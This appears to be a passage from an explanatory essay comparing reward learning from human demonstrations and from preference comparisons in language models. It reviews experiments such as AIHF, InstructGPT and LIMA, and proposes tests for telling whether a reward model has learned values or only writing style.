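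The formula can score answers to prompts that have no demonstration. Zhang and colleagues used this to continue training the model on its own answers to prompts from a second dataset, without demonstrations or ratings for them. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. Running SFT for longer instead made the model overfit, lowering the average to 24.2 and accuracy in mathematics from 46 to 29 per cent.

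They also compared their reward with a publicly available reward model trained on preferences. On a test of instruction following, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 28.4 per cent after SFT, 31.1 per cent after further training with the preference-based reward, and 41.5 per cent with the reward from demonstrations. Of these language-model experiments, this one comes closest to a direct comparison of rewards learned from behaviour and from feedback.

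The comparison isn't fair, though, because Zhang and colleagues derived their own reward from the model they were training, but took the preference-based reward model from elsewhere and didn't fit it to that model's answers. They also give no result for the preference-based version on their conversation test, where I would expect preferences to be most useful. They add that their reward generalises less well when the pretrained model is weak or the demonstrations are poor.

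### One reward for both kinds of data

Developers usually use demonstrations first, for SFT, and comparisons afterwards, for the reward model. In 2024 Li and colleagues proposed a method called AIHF that fits one reward function to both at once. It looks for the reward function r that maximises

γ × (average log-probability of the demonstrations) + α × (average log-probability of the comparisons)

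The first term uses the policy that would be best under r, and the second uses the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights γ and α set how much each kind of data counts. With γ = 0, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF.

Zeng and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Category | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
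|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversation | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| Safety | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 76.8% |
| Average, including ordinary conversation | 71.2% | 72.6% |

Nearly all the gain is in reasoning. Demonstrations may be especially useful there because a correct solution contains steps that the model's own attempts lack. But the joint method also had more data, so adding more comparisons instead of demonstrations might have produced some of the same gain. AI models produced both datasets, including the preference labels, so this experiment doesn't test human feedback either.

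### How much approval a pretrained model needs

If Christiano's semi-supervised argument is right, a learner with enough experience of human behaviour will need little approval data. Pretraining provides a version of that experience, since text records what people did when they wanted to persuade, complain, apologise or explain. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, while UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of response comparisons, covers about 64,000 prompts.

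The early results fit the prediction. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a family of models that it trained on demonstrations and then on people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In 2023 LIMA described a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no comparisons. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. By contrast, the robots of 2017 started with no information about people and needed 700 comparisons to learn a single task.

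LIMA is indirect evidence about Christiano's prediction, because its examples were demonstrations and the prediction concerns approval. LIMA concludes that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, 1,000 examples may have been enough because the model had little left to learn about anyone's values, or because the examples taught it only how a good answer looks.

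More recent experiments show that a small amount of data can change a pretrained model substantially, and can make it worse at some tasks. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their Mistral model on 9,000 extra demonstrations, its length-adjusted win rate in a conversation test rose from 9 to 23 per cent, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 46 to 35 per cent.

In the experiments of Wiliński and colleagues, 500 demonstrations were far too few to show the model what each audience needed, even though it had already learned from human text and from instructions. SFT on 500 raised the win rate to 57.9 per cent, and the whole gain came from answers for children. With 4,000, the win rate was 79.0 per cent and answers for adults improved too. These examples were all demonstrations, and the same number of ratings might have done better or worse.

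The effect of demonstrations also varied between models. After SFT on the same 4,000 answers, Qwen had a win rate of 79.0 per cent against its earlier self, while Gemma was about even with its earlier self at 50.1 per cent. The difference could come from the training settings or from how good each model already was. It also raises the possibility that a model's background affects which values it infers from limited data.

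This matters for reward models because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. Where the comparisons don't settle which answer is better, the scores may reflect what the pretrained model learned from text. A developer could test this by fitting reward models built from several pretrained models to the same comparisons, then comparing their scores on questions the comparisons didn't cover. Consistent differences would have to come from the starting models.

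What a model learns from text about people in general could help it learn a supervisor's values, but could also mislead it, since she may not be typical. If most businesses in the training text give refunds generously and she doesn't, a model with few of her ratings will probably assume that she does too. It then needs enough ratings to learn both how she differs from other people and how her ratings relate to her goals.

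To test Christiano's prediction directly, researchers would have to vary how much human behaviour a model has seen while keeping the approval data the same. They could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text that never mentions refunds, then count how many ratings each needs to predict the supervisor's verdicts on refunds. If observing human behaviour can replace most of the ratings, the first model should need far fewer.

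### Telling values from style

A model can achieve a high win rate by learning what people want or by learning to write in a way the judge likes. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measured gain may come from style or length. In a check that suggests how much style could matter, their discriminator scored a demonstration above an answer from a different model about 88 per cent of the time. This fell to about 68 per cent when GPT-5.1 wrote both answers, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one without. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

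The demonstrations may therefore stand out partly because GPT-5.1 wrote them. The drop could also mean that GPT-5.1's ordinary answers already had many of the same virtues. In earlier work, Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator on answers from one model before and after SFT, so that it would be less likely to learn who wrote each answer.

Ordinary test questions do little to show whether a reward model has learned values or style, because good answers tend to be well written. If the more useful of two replies is also the more polished in 90 per cent of test pairs, a reward model that scores only polish will pick the useful reply 90 per cent of the time. If an editor then rewrites the pairs so that the less useful reply is always more polished, that model will be wrong every time, while one that scores usefulness will still be right.

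Another test is to change the facts. The supervisor's assistant could find out that customers have stopped reading long replies and now write back to ask for a summary. If it has learned that the supervisor wants to save customers from writing again, it should switch to shorter replies without new ratings, but if it has learned only that she likes thorough replies, it will keep writing long ones. A developer could also let the assistant issue refunds itself, a task where elegant wording doesn't affect the outcome.

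In these tests, someone has to decide which reply is really more useful. Laidlaw and colleagues could check AssistanceZero's guesses against the blueprint of the house, but a supervisor has nothing comparable for judging replies. The best substitute may be to ask customers afterwards whether the reply solved their problem.

The same tests would allow a fairer comparison of behaviour and feedback. Researchers could ask one group of people to write replies and a similar group to spend the same number of hours comparing a model's replies. They could then train one copy of a pretrained model on the written replies, another on the comparisons, and a third on both, with half the hours spent on each.
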